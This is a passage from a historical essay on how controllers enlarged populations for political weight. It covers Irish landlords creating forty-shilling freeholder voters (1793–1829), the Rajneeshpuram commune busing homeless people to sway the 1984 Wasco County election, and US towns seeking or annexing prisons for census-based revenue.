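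Spratt's reaction is better evidence of his motive. In February 1861 he published a letter to a Louisiana delegate attacking the ban, which was already in the provisional constitution. If the ban became permanent, he wrote, "our whole movement is defeated". He complained that it would brand slavery as wrong and "abolitionize" the border states. He no longer had a northern majority to overcome, but he wanted the trade as much as before.

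## Irish landlords and the forty-shilling freeholders, 1793 to 1829

An Irish landlord who gave a tenant the vote could expect to direct that vote himself, whereas a planter who imported Africans to increase southern power, as Spratt urged, would have shared any gain in representation with every voter in his state. The landlord therefore hardly faced the free-rider problem that weakened a slaveholder's incentive, so Ireland is a good place to look for controllers who enlarged a group because it counted politically.

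### How a lease made a voter

Only freeholders whose land was worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year to them could vote in Irish counties. An English freeholder usually owned his land. nidirect's *About freeholders' records* explains that an Irish freeholder could also be a tenant whose lease lasted for his own lifetime or the lifetimes of other people named in it. He became a forty-shilling freeholder by swearing that he made at least that much from the holding after rent. A tenant who held his land from year to year could not vote.

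Only Protestants could vote until 1793, when the Irish Parliament admitted Catholics on the same terms. Most landlords were Protestants and most tenants were Catholics, so this greatly increased the number of tenants a landlord could make into voters. He only had to grant a tenant a lease for life on a plot, however small, and have him registered. The tenant had to register a year before he voted and, according to MC Research, an Act of 1795 required him to register again every eight years.

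The oath was easy to abuse. Witnesses described the abuses to a parliamentary inquiry into the state of Ireland, and Edward Littleton, an English MP, read their evidence to the House of Commons in April 1825 (*HC Deb 26 April 1825 vol 13 cc176-247*). Blake, a Catholic barrister, said that tenants generally paid the full market rent, built mud huts, and swore that the land was worth forty shillings a year to them when the money came from their own labour. Daniel O'Connell, who led the campaign for Catholic political rights, said that two friendly magistrates could register men who had no valid lease, and that the person whose lifetime set the length of the lease could be described so vaguely that he would be "either dead or living, as they please" at the next election.

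Registration cost about a shilling. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, said that tenants would not pay even that, and that a landlord, candidate or political club paid it for them (The Peel Web, *The Duke of Wellington's speeches on Catholic Emancipation (19)*). He believed that middlemen, who leased large farms and sublet them, had started making freeholders soon after 1793 to gain influence, and that great landowners had copied them.

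Landlords often registered tenants in groups. On 26 April 1825, seventeen tenants of the Reverend Joseph Story, all from Murmud, registered in County Cavan, most of them with leases that depended on the life of one man, Robert Burrowes. The *Registry of Freeholders in the County of Cavan* also lists leases that depended on the lives of the Duke of Sussex and of Princess Victoria, the future queen, who was about six. A child was likely to live for a long time, and nobody could hide or invent a royal death. In 1826, 7,110 of the county's 7,814 registered voters were forty-shilling freeholders.

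### How landlords collected the votes

Voters declared their choice aloud in front of the candidates' agents. Richard Sheil, another Catholic barrister, told the inquiry that landlords drove tenants to the polls "in droves". O'Connell said that in many places people regarded the forty-shilling freeholder as part of the estate's livestock. According to Littleton, a candidate who canvassed another gentleman's tenants could expect a duel.

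A lease for lives was hard to break, so landlords punished disobedience by withdrawing favours that the lease did not guarantee. Hugh Wallace told the inquiry that tenants on many estates always owed half a year's rent, which the landlord could demand at once. A landlord could also stop a tenant from cutting turf on the estate's bog, which left the family without winter fuel. Dennis Browne, an MP whose family depended heavily on Catholic forty-shilling voters, agreed that tenants would not dare to oppose their landlords "because they owe us generally double what they have to pay us". He was speaking against his family's interest, so his evidence deserves more weight than that of the franchise's critics.

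The votes were valuable because each county elected two members of parliament, who sat at Westminster after Ireland joined the United Kingdom in 1801. The Beresford family held one of County Waterford's seats from then until 1826, and in 1812 critics claimed that its connections filled a quarter of the patronage posts in Ireland. Yet the county had only 2,199 forty-shilling freeholders in 1825, according to Broderick's *The Waterford County Election of 1826*. A great Irish landowner could come close to controlling a seat with several hundred tenants, whereas it took 55,000 slaves to gain one seat in the US House in the 1790s.

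Suppose a family valued a county seat at £1,000 a year and needed the votes of a thousand obedient tenants to hold it. Each tenant's vote would have been worth £1 a year to the family, half the income he swore he made from his land. That could plausibly have affected how landlords let small plots.

Landlords could also cancel out one another's gains. If two rivals each registered 500 more tenants, neither gained an advantage over the other, but it wasn't safe for either to stop. Leslie Foster, the MP for Louth, complained to the inquiry that the extra votes swamped those of farmers with freeholds worth £20 or £50 a year.

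### How many voters landlords registered

Wellington gave the House of Lords figures for six counties to show how little education the voters had.

| County | Forty-shilling freeholders registered from 1822 to 1829 | Share who could not write their names |
|---|---|---|
| Antrim | 6,126 | 29% |
| Armagh | 8,813 | 41% |
| Clare | 10,753 | 36% |
| Limerick | 4,632 | 72% |
| Mayo | 21,672 | 89% |
| Waterford | 5,335 | 64% |

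These figures include men renewing an earlier registration, so they overstate the number of new voters. Waterford's total is more than twice its number of forty-shilling voters in 1825. Landlords and the Catholic campaigners who opposed them may have registered many more voters after that year, but some names probably appear twice.

The House of Commons' *Accounts Relating to Freeholders* gives a longer series for County Down, in the north. It lists 23 forty-shilling registrations there in 1795 and 8,199 in 1796. Most of that jump probably came from existing voters complying with the new registration law. But 1796 was also the year before a general election, and another 6,444 registrations came in 1801, the year before the 1802 election, when the 1796 registrations were still valid for several years. Landlords who wanted votes would have registered tenants about a year before an election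 because of the waiting period. South Carolina's legislature, by contrast, had kept its ports closed to slave imports through two censuses.

| Years | Forty-shilling registrations in County Down | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1796–1803 | 16,065 | 2,008 |
| 1804–1811 | 15,010 | 1,876 |
| 1812–1819 | 14,623 | 1,828 |
| 1820–1823 | 3,364 | 841 |

Because a registration lasted eight years, each of the first three totals roughly shows how many forty-shilling voters Down had by the end of the period it covers. After the first rush, the number did not grow. One reason may be that landlords had little reason to pay for more voters, since the county's politics were settled and nobody contested its seats in 1820. In County Dublin, landlords and candidates never registered more than about 560 forty-shilling freeholders in a year, according to the House of Commons' *Account of Numbers of Freeholders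 registered in Counties, Cities and Towns*. Landlords everywhere had an incentive to make voters, but those in Mayo evidently responded to it far more than those around Dublin.

### The elections of 1826 and 1828

In 1823 O'Connell founded the Catholic Association to campaign for Catholic emancipation, the right of Catholics to sit in Parliament. The next year he opened it to anyone who paid a penny a month. By March 1825 County Waterford had sent it £739, about what 12,000 people would have given over that time at a penny a month, though some gave more.

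At the general election of 1826, Lord George Beresford, who opposed emancipation, defended his Waterford seat against Henry Villiers Stuart, a Protestant landowner who supported it. Thomas Wyse, a local Catholic leader, proposed asking tenants to vote against their own landlords. O'Connell at first doubted that they would, and Wyse estimated that Beresford was more than 600 votes ahead. The committees that had collected the pennies became election committees, priests campaigned for Stuart, and he won by 1,357 votes to 527. Tenants also defied their landlords in Louth, Monaghan, Westmeath and Cavan, though with less preparation.

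Landlords then carried out their threats. In September 1826 people at a Catholic Association meeting in Waterford heard that 500 tenants on the Beresford estates had received eviction notices. Stuart's supporters had already set up an association to help tenants punished by their landlords, but almost a year after the election, evicted families were still writing to Dublin for money.

The punishments did not prevent a larger revolt in County Clare two years later. William Vesey Fitzgerald had to seek re-election because he had joined the cabinet. O'Connell stood against him, although as a Catholic he could not take the seat without swearing an oath that rejected his religion. According to the Clare County Library, O'Connell's ally O'Gorman Mahon promised that the Association's members would support voters from their private fortunes if necessary. O'Connell won by 2,057 votes to 982, backed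 by the tenants whom landlords had made into voters. In a letter reproduced by The Peel Web, Fitzgerald told Robert Peel, the home secretary, that he had polled "all the gentry and all the fifty-pound freeholders".

A landlord's control had depended on each tenant facing punishment alone. When most tenants disobeyed together, he could ruin some of them, but he lost a voter with each eviction, and a replacement had to wait a year before voting. The Association's promise of money made defiance less dangerous, and because tenants voted aloud, priests and neighbours could watch them as closely as landlords did.

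Some landlords said that their tenants had only changed masters. Foster had told the inquiry that a Catholic tenant chose between the landlord's punishment in this life and the one his priest threatened in the next. Priests certainly put pressure on voters. But Broderick describes subscribers who had followed politics for two years and resented paying taxes to the Protestant church, so many of them probably wanted Stuart to win. Nobody can tell how many would have voted for him if no priest had asked.

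An Irish tenant could vote for his landlord's opponent, so every voter a landlord created was also a risk to him. Slaves, by contrast, added to their owners' political weight regardless of the slaves' opinions of them. In 1984, the leaders of an Oregon commune faced the same problem as the Irish landlords.

### The Act of 1829

The government gave way on emancipation because of the result in Clare. In March 1829 Peel introduced one bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament and another to raise the qualification for Irish county voters from forty shillings to £10. Wellington told the Lords that landlords had made freeholders to gain influence but that "latterly" the influence had fallen into the hands of priests. He also objected to the perjury, but members had been hearing about that for years, and a similar proposal to raise the qualification had failed in 1825.

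The Lords, most of whom were landowners, gave the bill a second reading by 139 votes to 17. They may have accepted it partly as a condition of settling the Catholic question, but the vote fits Wellington's explanation, since landlords had little reason to defend votes they no longer controlled.

According to Barr's *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, the disfranchisement of the forty-shilling freeholders in 1829 cut the county electorate from about 216,000 to perhaps 37,000. It recovered to about 60,000 after Parliament gave the vote to some other leaseholders in 1832. In County Waterford, Beresford won back his seat in March 1830, according to Hansard's *Lord George Beresford*. By January 1837 the county had 1,510 voters, 926 of them £10 freeholders, according to Library Ireland's *Waterford Towns*.

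### Whether the franchise multiplied farms and people

Many contemporaries thought that landlords had added tenants as well as registering those they already had. Blake told the inquiry that the hope of political influence tempted landlords to subdivide their land. Foster made the strongest claim, that the forty-shilling franchise had added "very considerably" to the population and still more to its misery. William Sturges Bourne, an English MP, argued in May 1825 that subdivision would continue as long as there was a motive for it (*HC Deb 12 May 1825 vol 13 cc566-71*). Littleton, Blake and Sturges Bourne all wanted to raise the voting qualification, so they had reason to blame the franchise for as much harm as they could.

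Later historians accepted part of the claim. Lecky, in *Catholic Emancipation in Ireland* (1871), wrote that some landlords encouraged subdivision because it increased the number of voters they could control, but that many others could not stop it because of their leases, or did not try. Maguire, in *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*, also says that some landowners encouraged it for political reasons, but puts more weight on the demand for land. Neither gives figures for how much subdivision was political, and nobody made a national count of farms by size until 1841.

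A landlord could have made more voters without creating new farms, most simply by giving leases for life to tenants who already lived on the estate. Men who rented a farm jointly could also each claim a vote until Parliament stopped the practice in 1824. When some landlords expected an election before leaseholders could complete the year's wait to vote, they changed the paperwork to make the tenants look like outright owners. Foster described another group of voters, who had built huts on common land and had no landlord.

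Dividing a farm between two sons created another holding but did not immediately enlarge the family. For Foster to be right about population, the extra plots had to let people marry younger, have more children or keep more of them alive. They may well have done so, but a plot without a lease for life would have had the same effect on a family without giving the landlord a vote. Ireland had about 6.8 million people in 1821, or roughly 1.2 million families, so the 216,000 county voters came from at most about one family in six. The other families lived on small plots too. The franchise may have had a larger effect in Mayo, where voters were unusually numerous.

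Other causes explain much of the subdivision. A family could live on an acre or two of potatoes, far less land than it needed to live on grain. High grain prices during the wars with France, which ended in 1815, made farmers willing to pay more for land. Maguire says that the growing population and these prices tempted anyone with a long lease to divide the land, either to provide for relatives or to sublet it at a profit. A typical lease could last half a century or more, during which the landlord could neither raise the rent nor easily prevent subdivision.

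The franchise could have made this worse, because a landlord who wanted voters had to grant long leases. But Lecky says landlords had let most of Ireland on very long leases throughout the eighteenth century, when Catholics could not vote.

Littleton claimed that landlords were destroying their own incomes by creating so many freeholders, which would mean they valued votes more than rent. Blake's evidence suggests otherwise, since tenants who paid the full market rent for their plots cost the landlord little, at least at first. Until 1815 a landlord could often collect both high rents and votes from the same small farms, so his behaviour does not show which he valued more.

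After 1815 grain prices fell, and small tenants struggled to pay their rent. Maguire says that landowners gradually began to resist subdivision, grant fewer leases and combine small farms into larger ones. This change began while the franchise still gave them a political reason to keep small tenants, which lasted until 1829. Some landowners went on registering tenants in large numbers through the 1820s, as the figures for Mayo and Clare show. Landlords wanted voters throughout, but their interest in small farms depended much more on prices.

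Population had also been growing before Catholics could vote. The Peel Web dates the spread of very high rents to the years after 1780 and attributes it to population growth. Population continued to grow after the forty-shilling freeholders lost the vote. The census counted about 7.8 million people in 1831 and 8.2 million in 1841, an increase of 5 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the previous decade. Foster would have predicted this slowdown, but rising emigration and less profitable farming could also explain it, and historians doubt the accuracy of the early censuses. The evidence supports little more than Lecky's judgement that the Act checked subdivision "in some degree".

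Barr also notes that landlords granted steadily fewer leases after 1832, partly for political reasons. He cites the historian K. T. Hoppen's estimate that the electorate shrank between 1832 and 1850, although the population grew for most of that time.

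## Rajneeshpuram and the Wasco County election of 1984

Irish landlords turned tenants who already lived on their estates into voters. In the autumn of 1984, two months before a county election, the leaders of a religious commune in Oregon tried to gain voters faster by busing in homeless people from cities across the United States.

Rajneeshpuram was a commune of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. His organisation bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in 1981 for a reported $6 million to $7 million, according to papers that the State of Oregon compiled for its governor. By September 1984 about 1,500 followers lived there, most of them affluent and college-educated, according to Willamette Week's *In 1984, the Rajneeshees Bused 3,000 Homeless People* (2018). Rajneesh had taken a vow of silence, and his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran the commune.

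### The dispute over building

The followers were building what amounted to a city on farmland, which broke Oregon's land-use laws. They tried to incorporate the ranch as a city, a status that carried fewer restrictions. The state's attorney general argued that a city closed to outsiders was illegal, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Meanwhile, a court barred Rajneeshpuram from issuing most building permits and let Wasco County object to the others. In August 1984 the county objected to permits for two additions to existing homes.

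Three elected officials governed the county, so two seats would be enough to control it. The sheriff and district attorney were also up for election on 6 November.

The commune had already taken control of one local government. In 1982 residents of Antelope, a town of about 40 people near the ranch, tried to dissolve the town, but enough followers had moved in to outvote them. The followers won a majority on the council and renamed the town Rajneesh. A few dozen people had been enough to do this in Antelope, but Wasco County had about 12,000 registered voters.

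### The Share-a-Home programme

The commune announced the Share-a-Home programme on 6 September. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble*, a reprinted 1985 account, describes an offer of free bus travel, free room and board with no duty to work, and a free ticket home for anyone who disliked the place. Members chartered buses in cities across the country and charged them to Sheela's American Express card, according to The Oregonian's *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles with poison, homeless*. Each bus carried 20 to 30 people. Most of the first arrivals were Black men between 25 and 40.

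Richard Fleming, who spent ten days at Rajneeshpuram as a recruit, described his arrival for Willamette Week. Staff photographed him, asked about his schooling, jobs, health and government benefits, treated him for skin parasites, and gave him red and pink clothes and a numbered wristband. He slept in a heated cabin with two other men. A Detroit reporter found that American citizens over eighteen were reminded over a loudspeaker at dinner that they could register to vote. Some newcomers said that staff withheld food, clothing and bedding from anyone who refused, and one alleged a beating. Keyes (2014) writes in *A Strange but True Tale of Voter Fraud and Bioterrorism* that everyone had to register on getting off the bus. Fleming does not mention registering in his account of arriving, so the pressure may have varied.

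Many people left almost at once. The state police logged 380 arrivals and 125 departures between 12 and 20 September. On 21 September Sheela scolded the newcomers at a mass meeting, and 225 of them then went to the bus depot in Madras, a nearby town. The next day the leaders stopped promising return tickets to new arrivals. AP's *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984) reported that the commune had brought in 3,000 people by 10 October and that about 2,300 remained. According to The New Republic, the number may have peaked at around 3,500 in mid-October, though the commune told police at the start of November that 2,350 were there.

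The programme reportedly cost more than $1 million, or roughly $330 for each of 3,000 people. Transport was probably a little over a third of the total. A Democratic candidate for Congress complained to federal election officials that the commune had spent more than $250,000 on relocating people. About 2,000 had arrived by then, which comes to about $125 each. An advocate for Portland's homeless estimated that sending each person home would also cost $125.

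The commune also paid a reported $5.5 million for prefabricated housing for up to 1,400 people from an Idaho mining camp. That is nearly $4,000 a bed, but the commune could have kept the buildings after the election. Other people paid some of the programme's costs. Once the leaders stopped buying return tickets, they left newcomers in nearby towns, and the Salvation Army said it spent more than $100,000 to house them, feed them and send them home.

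### How close the commune came to a majority

The commune's 1,700 residents usually voted as a bloc, according to AP's *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984). The table assumes that all 1,700 were among the county's 12,000 registered voters, which overstates the commune's voting strength because some were foreigners. The last column gives the turnout among the other 10,300 voters at which the two sides would have tied.

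| Newcomers who vote | Commune's total votes | Commune's share if everyone else votes | Turnout of other voters that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,350 | 4,050 | 28% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 4,700 | 31% | 46% |
| 3,500 | 5,200 | 34% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 8,700 | 46% | 84% |

With 3,000 obedient newcomers, the commune could have won a two-way race only if more than half of the other voters had stayed home, which was unlikely in a presidential election year. In September a federal mediator told state officials that the commune planned to bring in 7,000 people by 1 January. That many could have won at an ordinary turnout, but the deadline was eight weeks after the vote.

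A bloc short of a majority would have won nothing, so the leaders also had reason to reduce the opposing vote. In September, members of the commune put salmonella on salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat, and 751 people fell ill. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes this as a trial run for keeping opponents from the polls.

Opponents tried to enlarge the electorate too, much as rival Irish landlords had matched each other's registrations. A group based in Albany, in western Oregon, wanted several thousand people from around the state to stay near The Dalles for a few days and register to vote. State officials warned that this was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

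### The registration halt and the hearings

Oregon's ordinary rules would not have kept the newcomers from voting. As the Longview Daily News explained, a voter needed only 20 days' residence in the state and could register as late as election day, so anyone who arrived by 17 October could meet the residence requirement.

On 10 October a group of newcomers went to the courthouse in The Dalles to register to vote. Sue Proffitt, the county clerk, told them she would reject every new application in the county until the election because she believed people were organising fraud. Each rejected applicant would automatically get a hearing. Two days later Norma Paulus, Oregon's secretary of state, announced she would hire 50 lawyers to conduct the hearings, according to *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (Berns, 1984).

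The lawyers were to check each applicant's age, citizenship and length of residence, and then decide whether the applicant intended to stay in the county after the election. Paulus said that neither the Oregon Supreme Court nor the U.S. Supreme Court had made clear how to judge intent. Her office therefore chose its own criteria, including where the applicant lived and worked and any history of community involvement.

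The commune asked a federal judge to block the procedure, but he ruled for the state. On 18 October, one day after the last date a newcomer could arrive and still vote, the commune announced that it would bring in no more people. By then it had delivered more than 3,000 registration cards to the clerk.

About 200 applicants came to the first hearings on 23 October, and officials accepted 14 of them. At that rate 3,000 cards would have produced about 210 voters. The commune's only declared candidate for the county board withdrew on 26 October, and no newcomers attended the second round of hearings on 1 November. Two days before the election the commune announced a boycott. Only 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, and almost none marked a choice in the county, state or federal races. Nearly all the newcomers had left by the end of the year.

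The hearings kept the newcomers off the rolls but may not have changed who won. Judging by the figures above, the commune was probably well short of a majority even before the hearings began.

### Charity or votes

The commune's spokeswoman said in September that the aim was "to share with some people who have been less fortunate". A few days later its leaders told police that they were training people in trades, and denied that they wanted voting power. The housing gives this account some support, since it was still not in use on the eve of the election, and leaders whose plan ended on 6 November would have had little reason to buy it. But leaders who expected to need the same voters again would have had reason to.

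The timing is strong evidence against the charitable explanation. About a week before the programme began, canvassers in The Dalles collected signatures to put two independent candidates for the county board on the ballot. A local newspaper traced their vehicle to an owner at Rajneeshpuram, and 194 of the signatures for one candidate came from voters there. Proffitt rejected both petitions, one because it had too few valid signatures and the other because the candidate had registered under two names. The commune then announced that two of its members would run as write-in candidates. It stopped the buses the day after the residence deadline, which would have been irrelevant to a charitable programme.

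Insiders described the plan after the commune collapsed in 1985. In The Oregonian's account, Sheela told her closest associates that Rajneesh was fed up with the county and wanted his people to win a seat on its board or control of it. She and her associates decided to make residents ill and add loyal voters to the rolls. People who had taken part in crimes had reason to blame Sheela and Rajneesh, but their story fits the petitions and the dates, which were on record before anyone faced trial.

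The convictions are weaker evidence about the busing of homeless people to the commune. Sheela served 29 months in prison for the poisonings and other crimes, and Rajneesh paid $400,000 in fines in an immigration case and left the country. The poisonings show how far the commune's leaders would go to win an election, but not why they invited homeless people to live with them.

The best evidence of motive may be that the newcomers offered the leaders little besides votes. The leaders collected no rent from them and promised not to require work, though the police understood that people in the new housing would work on the ranch. The commune did not want to feed its thousands of guests and could not manage them. There were fights and thefts, and staff put a tranquilliser in the beer to keep order.

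That autumn Sheela still sought a deal with the governor's office in which the commune would handle the homeless people it was leaving in Oregon's towns if the state solved three of the commune's problems, according to The Oregonian's *Rajneeshee leaders see enemies everywhere as questions compound*.

### Why the plan looked worth trying

The commune could expect far more political power from each added person than any slaveholding state could. Tens of thousands of enslaved Africans might have gained South Carolina one seat in the House of Representatives, and only after a census. In Wasco County, about 6,000 newcomers, who could vote after 20 days, would have been enough to take over the government if three-quarters of the other voters had turned out. At $330 each, they would have cost about $2 million, and the commune's festival in July 1984 had taken in an estimated $12 million.

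The leaders had no free-rider problem, because they paid for the buses and would have received the whole benefit of winning the election. They decided what the commune built and had been unable to get permits.

The commune's leaders could not be sure how the people they brought in would vote, the same weakness that had ruined the Irish landlords. Oregon's ballot was secret, so they could not even watch them vote. The newcomers had known the commune for only a few weeks, and hundreds had already left. Because the clerk had rejected the petitions, each supporter would also have had to write in a candidate's name.

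### What the residence test cost eligible people

Ray Phelps, who directed the state's elections division, promised that "no legitimate voter will be denied the right to vote", but the hearings probably did not meet that standard. Work and past involvement in the community were reasonable signs that someone meant to stay, but a homeless person who had arrived three weeks earlier could hardly have shown either, however sincere he was. Some newcomers did want to stay. Fleming sat at lunch beside one, a man not long out of Leavenworth federal prison, who expected to end up in prison again if he left. Sheela put him on the next bus out after he joked that the commune was kidnapping people, so his right to vote in Wasco County depended on her as well as on the state.

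Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants intended to stay. Most of the 3,000 never had a hearing, either because they had already left or because the commune had given up. A federal court in New York ruled the same year that officials could not refuse to register people merely because they lived on the street. Oregon tested applicants' intent to stay rather than their housing, but a person without a settled life was likely to fail.

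The halt also affected people who had nothing to do with the commune. Of the first 174 hearing notices, only 19 went to residents of Rajneeshpuram. Some of the other 155 probably went to opponents who had come to the county for the election, and some to ordinary residents who had registered late and now had to defend their applications at a hearing because of what the commune and its opponents were doing.

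Oregon's voters then approved a constitutional amendment that restricted late voter registration statewide. Keyes calls the restrictions onerous and points out that the existing law had already defeated the scheme. The Bulletin's *Oregon election law’s Rajneeshee hangover* describes the amendment as a minor barrier, but an unfortunate one in a state that otherwise makes voting easy.

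## Towns that sought or annexed prisons

Unlike the people whom Rajneeshpuram's leaders bused in, prisoners cannot vote in 48 states, so a town that takes in a prison gains population but no voters. The added population can bring the town money and give its voters extra weight in some elections. Most towns that sought prisons seem to have cared far more about jobs than about the count. The count mattered most to towns that annexed existing prisons.

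A prison town controls less than an Irish landlord did. Courts and legislatures determine how many people go to prison, and prison departments choose where to hold them. A town can only offer a site, lobby for a prison or move its own boundary.

### How prisoners become residents

The Census Bureau classes prisons as group quarters, along with nursing homes, college dormitories and military bases, and counts the occupants where the building stands. According to Lotke and Wagner's *Prisoners of the Census*, a warden may simply supply a headcount, and the bureau discards any home address a prisoner writes on a form. In 2000, Dallas County had convicted 15 per cent of the people in Texas's state prisons and held none of them. Walker County had convicted 0.2 per cent and held 10.4 per cent, and prisoners made up 22 per cent of the county's population.

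The clearest financial reward comes from shared revenue, the state tax money that some states pay to local governments according to population. North Carolina divides part of its sales tax this way, while Texas shares hardly anything. Suppose a state divides a sum *S* among towns with a combined population of *M*. A town of *p* people receives *S* × *p* ÷ *M*. If it annexes a prison with *n* inmates who previously lived outside any town, it receives

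*S* × (*p* + *n*) ÷ (*M* + *n*)

A small town in a large state gains about *S* ÷ *M* per prisoner, roughly what it already received for each free resident. The other towns together lose the same amount, but each loses very little.

Prison towns benefit less reliably from federal grants. Wagner (2010), in *Prison town says census count cost funds*, points out that most federal money goes to states as block grants, so it makes no difference where in a state prisoners are counted. But some programmes favour prison towns. In Coxsackie, New York, prisoners made up 27.5 per cent of the population in 1990. According to Huling (2002), in *Building a Prison Economy in Rural America*, they earned little or nothing, which lowered the town's median income and made it eligible for more federal housing money.

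Prisoners also count toward the population of voting districts. The median district for a state's lower house had 37,564 people in 2000, so a prison with 1,000 inmates would be nearly 3 per cent of a district that size. A prison could make up most of a county board or town council district, and the few voters outside its walls would elect a member by themselves.

### What towns offered and what they wanted

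Calvin Beale, a demographer at the U.S. Department of Agriculture, found that an average of four prisons a year opened in rural areas in the 1960s and 1970s, 16 a year in the 1980s and 24.5 a year in the 1990s. According to Clement, about 57 per cent of the new prisons of the 1990s went to non-metropolitan counties, which had 19 per cent of the country's people. Many of these places had lost farms, mines or factories, and their leaders competed for prisons, which other towns had once fought to keep out.

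*Big Prisons, Small Towns* (King, Mauer and Huling, 2003) reports that Abilene, Texas, offered the state a package worth more than $4 million to attract a prison. It included a 316-acre site, more than 1,100 acres of farmland that could produce $500,000 worth of cotton a year, housing for prison staff and the use of a private plane. Altamont, New York, set aside 100 acres when the governor proposed three new prisons in 1996. Residents of Fremont County, Colorado, put up $160,000 to buy land for a federal prison, according to *Time*.

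These offers were risky for towns. Bonne Terre, Missouri, bought land for a state prison and issued bonds to help pay for $14 million in roads, sewers and water lines. The state then ran short of money and delayed the opening, which left the town in debt.

Officials usually said that they wanted jobs. In Russell (2025), *Some economies in rural America hit especially hard by prison closures*, Tom Scozzafava of Moriah, New York, explains why he wanted a state prison there: "Jobs. You know, we needed the jobs." Ernie Preate, a former attorney general of Pennsylvania, told Huling that the state had a policy of using prisons to stimulate depressed rural areas.

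Officials might have found it awkward to admit that they wanted prisoners for the census money, but the other industries they pursued are consistent with their statements. Huling lists prisons, casinos and large hog or poultry plants as the three leading enterprises rural areas sought in these years. Casinos and hog plants bring workers but no inmates for the census to count. Appleton's city manager tried to attract a casino before he turned to a prison.

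Fees and utilities also attracted towns, especially where a private company ran the prison. MuckRock's *The Private Prison Primer* describes towns that sign a contract with a government agency, pass the work to a company and keep an administrative fee of up to $15,000 a month. Other towns collect a commission of about $2 a day per prisoner. A prison could also help pay for pipes that a town already needed. The federal complex in Fremont County helped the nearest town buy a new water system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prison Town Locked Into Role as Home to Nation's Toughest Felons* (1994).

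Money tied to population seems to have ranked third among towns' reasons for seeking prisons. In Prison Legal News' *Prisoners, Politics, Money and the Census*, a spokesman for the Illinois prison department called it "one of the sidebar selling points of a prison", particularly in a small community. The mayor of Coxsackie told reporters that he was not about to change the count if it helped his town. His answer shows that he was glad to have the money, but it doesn't show that the town had sought its prisons to get it.

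The table below estimates the yearly value of one prisoner to a town. It assumes 30 prison workers for every 100 inmates, Huling's average for the 1990s, and pay of $32,432, a New York prison officer's salary after a year on the job in about 2003. Ruth Gilmore, a geographer who studied California's prison towns, found that existing residents got less than 20 per cent of the jobs at a new state prison, so the 20 per cent used in the first row is generous.

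| Source of income | Approximate yearly value per prisoner |
|---|---|
| Wages of existing residents who get prison jobs | $1,950 |
| Commission from a private prison, at $2 a day | $730 |
| State shared revenue in Florence, Arizona, after the 2020 census | $500–600 |
| Federal funds, by Minnesota officials' estimate of about 2002 | $200–300 |

The wages are worth more than the population money even when outsiders take four-fifths of the jobs. The comparison is rough, because some residents would have earned nearly as much elsewhere and the Arizona figure is about twenty years later than the wage. Wages also go to households, while commissions and shared revenue go to the town government. A council that was short of money might have preferred $500 it could spend to $1,950 in its residents' pay.

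The officials who explained why they had wanted prisons did not mention representation, and some local governments turned down the extra representation when they could have had it. Counting the prisoners would have given Coxsackie almost one more seat in the Greene County legislature, but the county left them out when it divided the seats. In Gulf County, Florida, a commissioner whose district included a prison wanted to count the inmates, and another accused him of wanting constituents who could not vote. That dispute began after the prisons had opened, so it is weak evidence of why the county had sought them.

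### Whether the jobs came

King and colleagues tested whether prisons brought the promised jobs in New York, which opened 38 prisons between 1982 and 2000, all upstate. They compared seven rural counties that gained prisons after 1982 with seven rural counties that had never had one, using data from 1976 to 2001.

| Change in | Counties that gained prisons | Counties without prisons | New York State |
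|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 1982–1988 | −42% | −44% | −51% |
| Unemployment rate, 1988–1992 | +64% | +55% | +105% |
| Unemployment rate, 1992–2001 | −41% | −38% | −43% |
| Income per person, 1982–2000 | +132% | +141% | +160% |

The study also included a regression that allowed for lasting differences between counties and for trends that had begun before a prison opened. It found no significant effect on unemployment or income. The Sentencing Project, which published the study, campaigns against mass imprisonment. Fourteen counties are too few to reveal a small gain, but the result does rule out the economic rescue that many towns expected.

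The seniority system explains much of the disappointment. New York sent new officers to prisons near New York City, and they waited years to transfer upstate. In 2000 the waiting list for the prison at Ogdensburg had 279 names. When a third prison opened in Malone in 1999, most of its roughly 750 jobs went to outsiders. "We didn't get a hundred," the village's community development director said. Private prisons hired more local people, but their annual officer turnover was 40.9 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent in government prisons.

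*The Prison Industry* (2004), by Gregory Hooks and colleagues, found much the same in a national study of prisons and employment in American counties from 1969 to 1994. The researchers later explained in Prison Legal News that they had separated non-metropolitan counties where employment had grown slowly in the previous decade from those where it had grown faster. New prisons made no significant difference to total employment in the faster-growing counties, but they held back growth in both private and total employment in the slower-growing ones.

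Terry Besser and Margaret Hanson of Iowa State University studied towns instead of counties, which should make a prison's effect easier to see. According to *Don't Build It Here*, they found that non-farm jobs, retail sales, household wages and house values all rose substantially less in prison towns than in other towns.

These comparisons could make the effects of prisons look worse than they were if struggling towns were more likely to get them. Daily Yonder (2024) reports that prisons tended to go to rural towns with larger shares of poor, Black and Latino residents, but that a town's unemployment rate did not significantly predict whether it would get one. The unemployment finding concerns which towns got prisons, and many others wanted one, so it does not rule out jobs as the motive. A town can also lose its young people and its better jobs without having high unemployment. The sociologist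 John Eason, in *Prisons as Panacea or Pariah?* (2017), calls the consequences for rural towns "countervailing", which fits the mixed local accounts better than simple failure does. In Malone, unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent by 2000, the lowest since 1975, though it had also fallen across the state.

The jobs did not appear, but this does not show that towns wanted something else. New York officials had forecast 367 jobs and a payroll of nearly $13 million for the 1999 prison at Malone, and most of the research came out after the boom was over. A town that kept asking for prisons after such a disappointment would be a better candidate for another motive. According to Huling, though, such towns lobbied for more prisons because their reputation as prison towns made it hard to attract other employers.

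### Florence and Buckeye, Arizona

The incentive is easier to isolate when a town annexes an existing prison, because the guards already have their jobs and the construction money has gone to others. The town gains mostly tax revenue, utility charges and the prison's population.

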